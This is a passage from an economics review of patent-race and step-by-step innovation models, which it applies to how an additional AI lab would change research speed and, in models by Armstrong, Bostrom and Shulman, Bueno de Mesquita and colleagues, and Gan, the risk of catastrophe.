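Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reach similar conclusions. In their main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and both put in more as the gap narrows. Vickers gives the numbers for a version in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. A firm leading by one stage works twice as hard as its rival, and a firm leading by two works four times as hard. Their combined effort falls quickly as the lead grows, to 75% of its level in an even race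 when the lead is one stage and 31% when it is two.

A leader may slow down as it approaches the goal. In another of Vickers's examples, where firms do not discount the future, a leader with two stages left has a rate of 0.31 against a rival with three. Once the leader has only one stage left, its rate falls to 0.17 because the rival is no longer close enough to make it hurry.

People in laboratory races follow these predictions only partly. Players in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) made the most effort when they were tied. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment on Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders did not outspend followers unless the followers were far behind.

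### A leader that can coast

The staged models assume that finishing a stage matters but that unsuccessful work within it counts for nothing. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets all past work count. A firm's discovery rate is

h = λu + γzᵠ,

where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge, which grows with effort and may decay over time. The numbers λ and γ set how much current and past work matter. The exponent ψ, written here as a superscript, sets whether extra knowledge brings constant, diminishing or increasing returns.

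A firm with a large stock of knowledge may make the discovery even if it does little new work, so it can cut its spending without losing much of its chance of winning. A follower has more reason to build up its own stock. When returns to knowledge are constant, the follower spends more than the leader and the gap closes, the opposite of what happens in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

The follower may still take too long to catch up. In one simulation, the follower starts with no knowledge, and the leader starts with one and a half times the level at which firms' knowledge would eventually settle. The follower works harder than the leader throughout but wins only about 28% of the time.

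Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, setting aside a few because of numerical problems. With constant returns, the follower always spent more than the leader. With increasing returns, the follower spent more at every point in only 13% of cases, because a leader with a large stock of knowledge then gains more from adding to it. A follower with little knowledge may hold back at first and start to catch up only after it has learned more.

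In this model, an entrant's progress also affects the leader's effort. A firm with enough knowledge tends to speed up as its rival learns, while one with little tends to slow down. But a firm's own knowledge usually affects its effort more than its rival's does, so a leader may keep reducing its effort even as the follower narrows the gap.

These results depend on a formula that adds past and current work together. As Doraszelski points out, if knowledge produced discoveries only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working. That seems closer to the situation of an AI lab, which cannot turn its know-how into a new model without staff and computing power. There is therefore less reason to expect a leader to reduce its effort in AI than in the simulations, though a lab with a large lead in know-how could still afford to spend less.

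### An incumbent that invests to keep an entrant out

An incumbent may also do research to protect the profits it already earns. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery treat the race as an auction in which the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent.

Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, two competing firms would be worth 40 each, and a newcomer can enter only if it gets a particular patent. The incumbent would lose 60 if the newcomer got the patent, so it will bid up to 60. The newcomer will bid no more than 40, so the incumbent wins by bidding just over 40. The incumbent will outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly is worth more than the two competing firms combined.

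An incumbent with no potential rival would spend nothing on a patented technology that is no better than its own. The possibility of entry raises research spending from 0 to 40, although nobody enters. However, Vickers shows that this depends on who commits money first. If the challenger has to go first, it bids nothing because it expects to lose its money, and the incumbent can win with a tiny bid. In Vickers's race with several moves, an incumbent that only wants to block a rival may just need to stay close enough to the goal to reach it before the rival does, in which case neither firm does any research.

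Pre-emption has two further problems, both of which apply to frontier AI. First, it becomes expensive when a newcomer has several ways to enter the market. If either of two patents would let the newcomer in, the incumbent must spend 80 to protect 60, so it gives up. Second, when there are several incumbents, one firm pays to block the newcomer but all of them benefit, so each would rather leave the blocking to another.

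In her reply, Reinganum (1983) returned to a memoryless race, where the bigger spender may lose. She also considered drastic inventions, which are so much better than the old technology that the old technology no longer limits the winner's price. An incumbent and an entrant then compete for the same new monopoly, but the incumbent has less reason to hurry because of Arrow's replacement effect, so the entrant invests more.

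The difference between the incumbent's and the entrant's discovery rates can be small. In the running-cost example, suppose the incumbent's existing business earns 5% of the prize per year. Without a challenger, the incumbent chooses a discovery rate of 0.23. When a challenger enters, the incumbent raises its rate to 0.66 and the entrant chooses 0.69. The incumbent can no longer protect its old profits by waiting, so it has much less reason to hold back.

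Uncertainty alone need not favor the entrant. If the values of 100, 40 and 40 apply in the same kind of race, with 100 equal to one unit of the prize, the incumbent's rate is 0.32 and the entrant's is 0.30. The incumbent therefore has a 52% chance of winning, whereas it was certain to win the auction. Gilbert reports other plausible examples with non-drastic inventions in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

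The entrant's response ratio is about 1.6 in the drastic case and 2.1 in the non-drastic case. The ratios are this high because the incumbent had little reason to hurry before the entrant arrived. Like the earlier figures for a second competitor, they are a poor guide to the effect of one more AI lab.

### What to find out about an entrant

An entrant's distance from the leader is how much longer than the leader it would take to finish if both spent the same amount. Its age may be a poor guide to this distance. A new AI lab whose founders have worked at the frontier may start close behind, while an older company with unsuitable methods may be far back. Public model releases can make the gap look too small or too large, since the leader or the entrant may have better systems that it has not released.

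The uncertainty of the remaining work also matters. If more spending reliably brings progress, a lead is hard to overcome, and a distant follower has little reason to try. If progress depends on ideas that might not work, a follower can stay in the race longer and may occasionally win. The follower then adds some chance of an earlier discovery, even if the leader ignores it.

Whether the follower can leapfrog the leader depends partly on what it can do before the leader responds. Its chances are better if its progress is hidden or if it uses a different method that makes the leader's experience less useful. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) finds that a follower tends to prefer the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average. A new lab may therefore try approaches that the leaders would not, which are less likely to duplicate existing work.

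In all these races, firms earn money only at the finish. Philippe Aghion's work on step-by-step innovation covers firms that also earn money along the way, as AI labs do. Even without such profits, leaders may react less when a competitor enters than when it catches up. In the example with two incumbents, their rates rise only from 0.70 to 0.71 when an entrant starts one stage behind, but reach 0.81 if it catches up. If AI labs behave the same way, most of their response to a new competitor could come years after its founding.

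## When a rival also cuts profits: Aghion's inverted U

A new competitor cuts both its rivals' current profits and the rewards of successful research. A firm gains more from innovating than before if its current profits fall by more than the rewards do, and less if the rewards fall by more.

The best-known model of this trade-off is from a 2005 paper by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. *Competition and Innovation* argues that as competition becomes stronger, innovation first rises and then falls, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U. The paper also reports this shape in British patent data. But its model has only two firms in each industry, and adding more can give quite different results.

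### Level firms and laggards

The model has many industries, each with two firms that sell identical products. Firms innovate one step at a time, and each step divides the cost of making a unit by the same number, γ. The two firms are either neck-and-neck or one step apart. The gap never grows wider, because the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous method if the leader innovates again. A leader therefore gains nothing from a further innovation and does no research.

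A leader can charge as much as the laggard's unit cost and still take the whole market. It earns π = 1 − 1/γ on each dollar of the industry's sales, and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms also earn nothing if they keep undercutting each other, but if they keep prices up, each can earn as much as half a leader's profit. Aghion and colleagues measure competition by Δ, the share of a leader's profit that a level firm does not earn. It runs from 1/2, when level firms collude perfectly, to 1, when they compete away all their profits.

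Innovating at a rate x costs a firm x²/2 a year. A laggard also catches up at a rate k without spending anything, by copying. If firms do not discount the future, each level firm's rate x and the laggard's own research rate y are

x = √(k² + 2Δπ) − k

y = √(k² + x² + 2π) − k − x.

More competition raises x, because a level firm that earns little has more to gain from taking the lead. This is the escape-competition effect. More competition also lowers y, because a laggard that catches up gets only a share of the level firms' profits, and that share is now smaller. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect.

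An industry alternates between the two states. It stays level for an average of 1/(2x) years, since either firm can break the tie, and then unlevel for an average of 1/(y + k) years. The frontier of technology advances once per cycle, when a level firm takes the lead. The other innovation in each cycle only lets the laggard catch up with its rival.

The table gives an example in which each step halves costs, so that π is 0.5, and the copying rate is 0.3 a year.

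| Competition | Level firm's profit as a share of a leader's | Each level firm's rate | Laggard's rate, including copying | Years level | Years unlevel | Years per advance of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 2.55 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| High | 0 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.86 | 2.53 |

From low to middle competition, the level period shortens by about three months and the unlevel period lengthens by a little over two, so the frontier advances faster. From middle to high competition, the level period shortens by less than two months and the unlevel period lengthens by more than two, so the frontier advances more slowly. As competition increases, the share of industries that are unlevel at any moment rises from 58% to 73%, and in those industries stronger competition discourages research.

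The hump is shallow in this example, with innovation only about 2% faster at a middle level of competition than at either extreme. Solving the equations for other values shows that innovation is never more than about 9% below its peak when the model produces an inverted U. The inverted U appears only if the copying rate k is between about 0.2 and 0.66 times the square root of π. With less copying, more competition always slows innovation, and with more copying, more competition always speeds it up.

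"Competition" in this model means how hard two firms fight, and the number of firms never changes. Breaking up a price-fixing agreement would move an industry along the curve, but the curve does not show the effect of a third firm arriving. The same limit applies to an earlier model that Aghion published in 2001 with Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers. It allows wider gaps between the two firms and measures competition by how readily customers switch between their products.

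An inverted U can also arise without any shift between level and unlevel industries. *Strategic R&D investment, competitive toughness and growth* (d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet, 2010) derives one for a single industry with a fixed number of firms, several of which may innovate at once. Tougher competition at first moves customers from the firms that failed to innovate to those that succeeded, so success is worth more. Once the unsuccessful firms have lost all their customers, even tougher competition only reduces the winners' margins.

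### More than two firms

In *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017) extend Aghion's models to any number of firms. In their model, some firms are tied at the frontier and the rest are one step behind. When a frontier firm innovates, it leads alone and all the others are one step behind it. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the predictions of the two-firm models do not hold in larger industries.

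With differentiated products, the two-firm model from 2001 typically predicts more innovation as products become closer substitutes. The number of firms has a smaller effect, and adding a firm can raise or lower innovation. Innovation peaks at three firms when products are moderately close substitutes and at five when they are very close substitutes. Going from three firms to two reduces innovation by about 16% in the first case and 20% in the second.

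Three identical firms each account for a third of the frontier's advances on average, so losing one would reduce innovation by 33% if the other two did not react. The fall of 16% to 20% therefore implies a response ratio of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the departing firm. Beyond the peak, the ratio for an added firm is negative.

With identical products, both effects can reverse. If laggards have no cost advantage in catching up, fiercer competition between two firms reduces innovation by about 10%, but adding firms increases it. Even in an industry of five or six firms, losing one can noticeably slow innovation.

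The difference comes from what a firm gains by pulling ahead. The table shows the extra profit a firm earns when it breaks a tie among all the firms in its industry, calculated from Gilbert and colleagues' profit formulas. Each step cuts costs by a sixth. The differentiated products are moderately close substitutes, and tied firms with identical products together earn half what a lone leader would.

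| Firms | Extra profit with differentiated products, as a share of industry sales | Extra profit with identical products, as a share of industry sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 15.0% |

When products are identical, a lone leader takes the whole market however many laggards there are. Adding a firm reduces what each tied firm earns but not what a lone leader earns, so firms have more incentive to escape the tie. When products differ, laggards keep some customers, so each additional firm also takes sales from the leader, which reduces the gain from pulling ahead.

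AI models are partly interchangeable. If customers quickly switch to the best model, the column for identical products is the better guide. If they stay with a supplier because of price, habit or a particular strength, one more lab also reduces the reward for leading.

### What copying does

Besides making a lead less profitable, spillovers help laggards catch up, which restores a close contest.

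Both effects appear in the two-firm example with middle competition. If laggards cannot copy at all, the frontier advances every 2.77 years. If copying alone would let a laggard catch up in 20 months on average, the frontier advances every 2.36 years. But if copying takes six months, the frontier advances every 3.27 years. As copying gets faster, each tied firm's research rate falls from 0.87 to 0.45 to 0.18. A moderate amount of copying still speeds up progress because it produces more ties, and in this model only tied firms push the frontier forward.

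This last assumption probably makes copying look more useful than it is. A real leader can keep innovating, so its industry's frontier can move before a laggard catches up.

Gilbert and colleagues model spillovers as lower research costs for firms that are behind. With two firms and identical products, they find an inverted U only when spillovers are intermediate. Stronger competition reduces innovation when spillovers are small and increases it when they are large.

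Spillovers also change the effect of adding or losing a firm. When products are differentiated and laggards can catch up at a tenth of the usual cost, losing one of only a few firms slows innovation more than it would without spillovers. In an industry with five or more firms, losing one has a modest effect with or without spillovers. When products are identical and catching up costs laggards 60% less than usual, adding a firm to an industry of two or three greatly increases innovation, but making two firms compete harder barely changes it.

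### The profit gap

Marshall and Parra (2019), in *Innovation and Competition*, separate an entrant's research from its effect on other firms' profits. In their model, one leader and n followers sell products, and any follower that innovates overtakes the leader directly. There may also be m outside inventors, which sell no products and auction their inventions to the firms that do.

Let V be the value of being the leader, W the value of being a follower, and P₁ and P₂ their yearly profits from sales. Each follower and outside inventor innovates at a rate x, at a cost of C(x) per year, and r is the discount rate. Then

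rV = P₁ − λ(V − W)

rW = P₂ + x(V − W) − C(x),

where λ = (n + m)x is the total research rate. The first equation says that a leader earns P₁ but loses V − W when somebody else innovates. A follower earns P₂, pays for its research and gains V − W if it succeeds.

Each follower raises its rate until the marginal cost of effort equals V − W, as in Lee and Wilde's race. V was a fixed prize in that race, but here a leader keeps its position only until the next innovation, so more researchers reduce V as well as W. If profits from sales stay the same, an additional researcher makes the others do less, rather than more as in Lee and Wilde's race. Total research still rises, so the response ratio is between 0 and 1.

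An entrant that sells products also changes the profit gap, P₁ − P₂. If the gap stays the same or grows, Marshall and Parra prove that total research must rise. If the gap shrinks, total research may rise or fall. With a research cost of x²/2, it falls when

(n + m) × (fall in the profit gap per added firm) > x[r + (n + m + 1)x].

The table applies their equations to a fifth firm joining a leader and three followers. Research at rate x costs x²/2, firms are very patient, and there are no outside inventors. Only the four followers do research after the fifth firm enters, so the response ratio compares the change in total research with one follower's research rate.

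| Change in the profit gap | Change in each existing follower's rate | Change in total research | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | −8% | +23% | 0.76 |
| None | −12% | +18% | 0.60 |
| −10% | −16% | +12% | 0.41 |
| −28% | −25% | None | 0 |
| −40% | −32% | −9% | −0.39 |

The fifth firm would slow the industry down only if it shrank the gap by more than 28%. With ten outside inventors, a fall of just over 7% would be enough, because the smaller gap would discourage all of them too, and the entrant's own research would be a smaller part of the total.

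How much the gap changes depends on how firms compete for customers. If they sell identical products and compete on price, the leader charges the followers' unit cost and the followers earn nothing, so adding another follower doesn't change the gap. In a standard model of differentiated products, adding a follower shrinks the gap.

The gap also shrinks in one of Marshall and Parra's examples, in which firms choose how much of an identical product to make and buyers spend a fixed total amount. A fifth firm reduces the gap by 10% if the leader's costs are 15% below the followers', but by only 3% if the leader's costs are half the followers'. In this market, a large technical lead protects the reward for innovation fairly well against additional competitors.

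Marshall and Parra also calculate cases in which adding a competitor slows innovation. With the same 15% advantage, a fifth firm reduces total research by about 6% when research is easy to expand, meaning that doubling a firm's research rate multiplies its costs, apart from a fixed cost, by only 2.1. When doubling the rate multiplies those costs by 2.6, the fifth firm increases total research by 2.5%. With two outside inventors in this second case, the fifth firm instead reduces total research by about 1%.

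Firms react more strongly to a change in reward when research is easy to expand. Under Gan's square-root rule, which the table above follows, doubling the rate costs four times as much. If that rule holds for AI, a modest fall in the profit gap is unlikely to outweigh the research a fifth lab adds, unless many other researchers are competing for the same reward.

In the main model, the leader does no research. Marshall and Parra also work out a version in which a leader can improve its product once more before a follower replaces it. This version has two profit gaps, one between followers and a new leader and another between a new leader and one that has improved its product. If neither gap shrinks when a firm enters, total research still rises.

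### Spending can fall while discovery speeds up

Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, add sales to Lee and Wilde's race. Firms sell an identical product while they compete to find a cheaper way of making it. The winner gets lower costs, but the losers stay in business. With h as a firm's own discovery rate and a as its rivals' combined rate, the firm's expected profit is

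(hP₁/r + aP₂/r + P₀ − C(h)) / (r + a + h).

Here P₀ is a firm's yearly profit before the discovery, P₁ is the winner's afterwards and P₂ is each loser's. If there are n firms, the original unit cost is s below the highest price any buyer would pay, and the discovery lowers it by d, these profits are

P₀ = s²/(n + 1)²

P₁ = (s + nd)²/(n + 1)²

P₂ = (s − d)²/(n + 1)².

A firm has two reasons to do research. Winning raises its profit from P₀ to P₁ and also keeps the firm from ending up with P₂. More competitors change both rewards.

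Delbono and Lambertini report three patterns. When research is unproductive or firms are impatient, total research spending is highest under monopoly and falls with each added firm. When research is productive and the discovery would cut costs a lot, spending rises with the number of firms. When research is productive but the cost reduction is small, spending follows an inverted U, which peaks at three firms in their example.

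But this model also follows the square-root rule, so a given amount of spending produces faster progress when more firms share it. The table shows the model's solution for the example that peaks at three firms.

| Firms | Total research spending (three firms = 100) | Total discovery rate (three firms = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 74 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 99 | 115 |
| 5 | 93 | 125 |
| 10 | 66 | 149 |

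The fifth firm reduces total spending by about 6% but raises the total discovery rate by about 9%, which gives a response ratio of about 0.4. The inverted U holds for how much firms spend, but not for how soon they make the discovery.

The pattern that favors monopoly comes from an algebra mistake. To solve for research effort, Delbono and Lambertini square an equation, which introduces a false solution, and they use that solution when research is unproductive. The false solution implies that a monopolist's spending would grow without limit as research became useless. With the true solution, spending also peaks at three firms in their example of unproductive research, and the total discovery rate rises as more firms join.

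The advantage of spreading money over many firms again depends on their research being independent, so we cannot tell from research budgets alone whether another AI lab speeds up progress.

### When firms can enter and leave

In *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly* (Goettler and Gordon, 2014), the number of firms is a result of the model. Firms improve the quality of their products, enter if they expect to profit and leave if they fall too far behind. A leader can extend its lead, and laggards may trail by several steps. The model is too complicated to solve with formulas, so Goettler and Gordon compute each firm's best decisions and run 10,000 simulations of an industry over 100 years.

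In Goettler and Gordon's model, innovation follows a pronounced inverted U as products become closer substitutes. At first, firms innovate more because better quality wins more customers. Later, the leader defends its position so strongly that laggards give up, and once they have fallen behind or left, the leader can slow down. The average number of firms falls from more than six to fewer than three. When they instead fix the number of firms at two, three or four, innovation only falls as products become closer substitutes, so the rising part of the curve depends on entry and exit.

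They also vary the cost of entry, which is closer to testing the effect of more competitors. As entry becomes cheaper, the average number of firms rises from about two to four and a half. The pace of innovation hardly changes, dipping slightly before it recovers. Entrants normally start three steps behind the frontier, and the second-placed firm reacts to them most. It works harder to keep them out, which brings it closer to the leader. In this part of the model, a leader with a smaller advantage gains less from a further innovation, so it slows down a little.

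The result changes when some entrants can start at the frontier. If a new firm has a 10% chance of doing so, the leader never becomes safe, and innovation declines little even when products are very close substitutes. Raising that chance has little further effect. By contrast, when Goettler and Gordon add a third firm far behind two others, those two barely change what they do.

Spillovers have a different effect in this model than in Aghion's because the leader can choose to keep innovating. When products are weak substitutes, spillovers reduce innovation by making it easier to catch up, and if they are large enough, the leader stops innovating and progress almost ends. When products are close substitutes, small spillovers speed up innovation because the leader tries to keep a valuable position, but larger ones slow it down because any lead becomes too short to be worth much.

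### A cheap imitator and a frontier rival

A company that cheaply reproduces existing AI models resembles Goettler and Gordon's distant entrant. It adds nothing directly to frontier progress and poses little immediate threat to the leader. But it can still affect research by taking profits from other companies and changing how quickly they expect to lose an advantage.

In Marshall and Parra's model, with patient firms and a research cost of x²/2, total research is proportional to the square root of the gap between the leader's profit and a follower's, if the number of firms doing research stays the same. An imitator that does no research and narrows this gap by 10% therefore slows research by about 5%. This could happen if it copies the leader's newest product and takes customers mainly from the leader. But if it sells an older level of quality cheaply, it may take more profit from the followers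 than from the leader. If that widens the gap by 10%, research speeds up by about 5%, because followers have more to gain from catching up. This assumes they can still pay for their research. A follower that funds its research from sales might have to cut back.

A true frontier rival resembles the additional firms in Gilbert and colleagues' model, or the entrants that start at the frontier in Goettler and Gordon's. It does its own research and can take the lead, so it gives the others a reason to escape a tie, but it also makes any lead they win less secure. When there are only two or three other firms, the models mostly predict faster progress. For a fifth firm, the examples of Marshall and Parra and of Delbono and Lambertini with a square-root rule for research give response ratios of about 0.4 to 0.6 when the profit gap is unchanged or shrinks by a tenth. Gilbert and colleagues' differentiated-product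 case can give a ratio below 0.

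## Models of adding one more AI lab

In models of AI races, labs compete for a prize but also share a risk of catastrophe, and most of these models let labs give up some safety for speed. An additional lab can therefore change both how soon the technology arrives and how dangerous it is, but speed and danger do not always rise or fall together.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, released as a report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016) contains the first such model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

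A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain per unit of safety is se/μ. The cost is a more dangerous AI, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

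s = μ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Each additional team lowers everyone's safety level, because a team in a crowded field is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e set to 0.5. Skimping on safety can make up for the largest possible difference in capability when μ is 1, but only a fifth of that difference when μ is 5.

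| What teams know | Disaster risk with μ = 1: 2 teams | 5 teams | Disaster risk with μ = 5: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger in only one of these cases, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts corners if the second team is close behind, and adding teams usually narrows that gap.

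The model has no dates, but a higher winning score can be read as an earlier arrival of the technology. When teams know nothing and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the average winning score by 0.77. Of this, 0.17 comes from the best team being more capable and 0.6 from lower safety. When extra teams reduce the danger, the winning score still rises, because the best of five teams is more capable than the best of two. More competitors can therefore bring a technology sooner and more safely, but only if cutting safety adds little to a team's score.

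### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Teams in that model do not compete for staff or computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety.

When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. As an illustration, suppose two labs have 100 units between them and spend 60% on speed and the rest on safety. If a third lab takes a share of the same 100 units and all three then spend 70% on speed, spending on speed rises from 60 to 70 and spending on safety falls from 40 to 30. Total speed rises even though the third lab added no resources. This effect is separate from the earlier square-root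 example, where splitting the pool made computing power more productive.

Because firms spend less on safety as their number grows, AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe, and achieving it is worth less on average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

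For example, suppose three labs are racing and a fourth is deciding whether to join. The winner earns 1 if its AGI is safe, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every lab 6. Achieving AGI is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 to the winner, so a lab with no rivals would not build it. If the fourth lab stays out, it still faces the risk of catastrophe and expects −1.2. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning, it expects 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, which is better. All four would prefer that nobody built AGI, since each would get 0.

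The harm from a catastrophe is the same in both options the fourth lab compares, so it cancels out, and a worse catastrophe need not discourage anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy AGI despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential damage increases.

However, the cancellation holds only if the newcomer adds little danger. In the example, the fourth lab should stay out if joining would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 23%. If the loss from a catastrophe were 60 instead of 6, an increase of a third of a percentage point would be enough reason to stay out. A lab that believes the stakes are enormous can therefore justify joining only if it believes that doing so would hardly affect the risk, or would reduce it.

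An entrant could reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by being more careful. If every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. According to UChicago Harris, the extra resources may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. An entrant that brings its own chips may therefore have quite a different effect from one that takes chips from other firms.

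### Gan's race for an early finish

In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. The lab chooses what share of it, x, to use for capability research. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

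A lab that goes slowly reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level, exposed to the remaining danger. At every pace the labs choose with Gan's inputs, the added knowledge reduces danger more than the longer exposure raises it, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

The table lists the symbols and their values when there are three labs. The letter V stood for the prize in the earlier models but has a different meaning here.

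| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| x | Share of a lab's computing power spent on capability research | 50% |
| T | Months a lab takes to complete the takeoff | 18 |
| H | Total danger over the takeoff at a given pace; the chance of survival is e⁻ᴴ | 1.39 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.25% a month |
| Π | Prize for commercial leadership | 3 times B |
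| B | What a lab is worth if it survives, apart from the prize | – |
| π | Prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| p | A lab's chance of winning the prize | 1/3 |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds | 0.075 |
| V | Reduction in H from one more month of delay | 8.3% a month |

A lab's payoff is the product of three terms:

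payoff = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first term is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, which in Gan's main version depends on the average of H across the labs. The second term reduces the payoff if the lab finishes later. The last term is what the lab can expect to own if everyone survives.

The prize goes to lab n with probability

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs).

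If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery and finishing earlier does not help. If κ is very large, the first lab to finish almost always wins. Each lab's odds depend only on the differences between finishing dates, so they don't change if every lab finishes a month earlier.

Suppose now that all labs go at the same pace and one considers going slightly faster. Per month saved, its payoff changes in three ways, as a proportion of what it was:

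- It gains r, because it gets its reward sooner.
- Its chance of winning rises by κp(1 − p). With N equal labs, p is 1/N, so the rise is κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by Π and dividing by the lab's expected reward, Π/N + B, gives a gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.
- Its own H rises by V. That raises the average by only V/N, which is the loss the lab counts.

The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the two gains:

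V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's racing condition,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the danger by at least that much. Under Gan's inputs, V is higher when labs go faster, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. With three labs, Nr is 0.75% a month and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%. If the prize did not depend on speed, three labs would take 55 months instead of 18.

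Adding another lab raises both parts of the hurdle. The first part, Nr, grows because each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. The second part grows because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from, and this effect outweighs the fall in π.

| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
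| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

As in the memoryless races, the second competitor makes by far the largest difference. But all of the acceleration in Gan's table comes from labs reacting to one another, because their progress does not depend on luck and each lab must cover the whole distance alone. If the existing labs ignored a newcomer, the takeoff period would not change, whereas in a memoryless race the newcomer's own attempts would still shorten the wait.

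The numbers come from assumed inputs, not measurements of any lab. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and that three labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose the κ that made that split the labs' best choice. The row for three labs is therefore mostly an input, and only the other rows are results.

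A different κ would matter as much as a different number of labs. If head starts were half as decisive, three labs would take 29.4 months, slightly longer than two labs take in the table. If head starts were twice as decisive, three labs would be at the 95% limit, and adding a fourth would have no effect. Three labs would also be at the limit, and a fourth would again have no effect, if κ were unchanged but a takeoff at the 50% research share lasted 12 months instead of 18.

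The jump to 95% when the fourth lab enters also looks too large. Together with the 5% for safety, it leaves no computing power for customers. This doesn't hurt labs in the model because their payoff leaves out revenue during the takeoff. Real labs need that revenue to pay for research, so they have a reason to stay well below 95%.

### When each lab adds its own danger

The main version of Gan's model averages the danger across labs. At any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or five, so each newcomer makes every other lab's research less dangerous. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the effect of competition on incentives, not to describe physical risk.

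The alternative is to let each lab carry a fixed danger, which Gan sets at a third of H so that the three-lab case stays the same. A lab then counts a third of the danger from its own speed, however many rivals it has, and the racing condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

The first part no longer depends on the number of labs, while the second is highest at three labs and falls as more are added. In the next table, the hurdles are calculated from this formula, and the other columns are approximate values interpolated from Gan's published results.

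| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 34% | 20 months | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 43% | 19 months | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 34% | 20 months | 87% |

In this version, a fourth lab slows the takeoff by about a month instead of speeding it up by more than three months. Total danger still rises, because one more source of danger outweighs the greater caution of each lab. If five labs each behaved exactly as each lab does in a field of two, they would create two and a half times as much cumulative danger. If one of five labs left, the technology would arrive slightly sooner and more safely.

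### Competitors that make each other more careful

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that more competitors can reduce the total danger. Each of N players decides how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, and a player's chance of winning is its strength raised to a power α, divided by the sum of all players' strengths raised to the same power. But if anyone exceeds an unknown limit, a catastrophe destroys everyone, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice.

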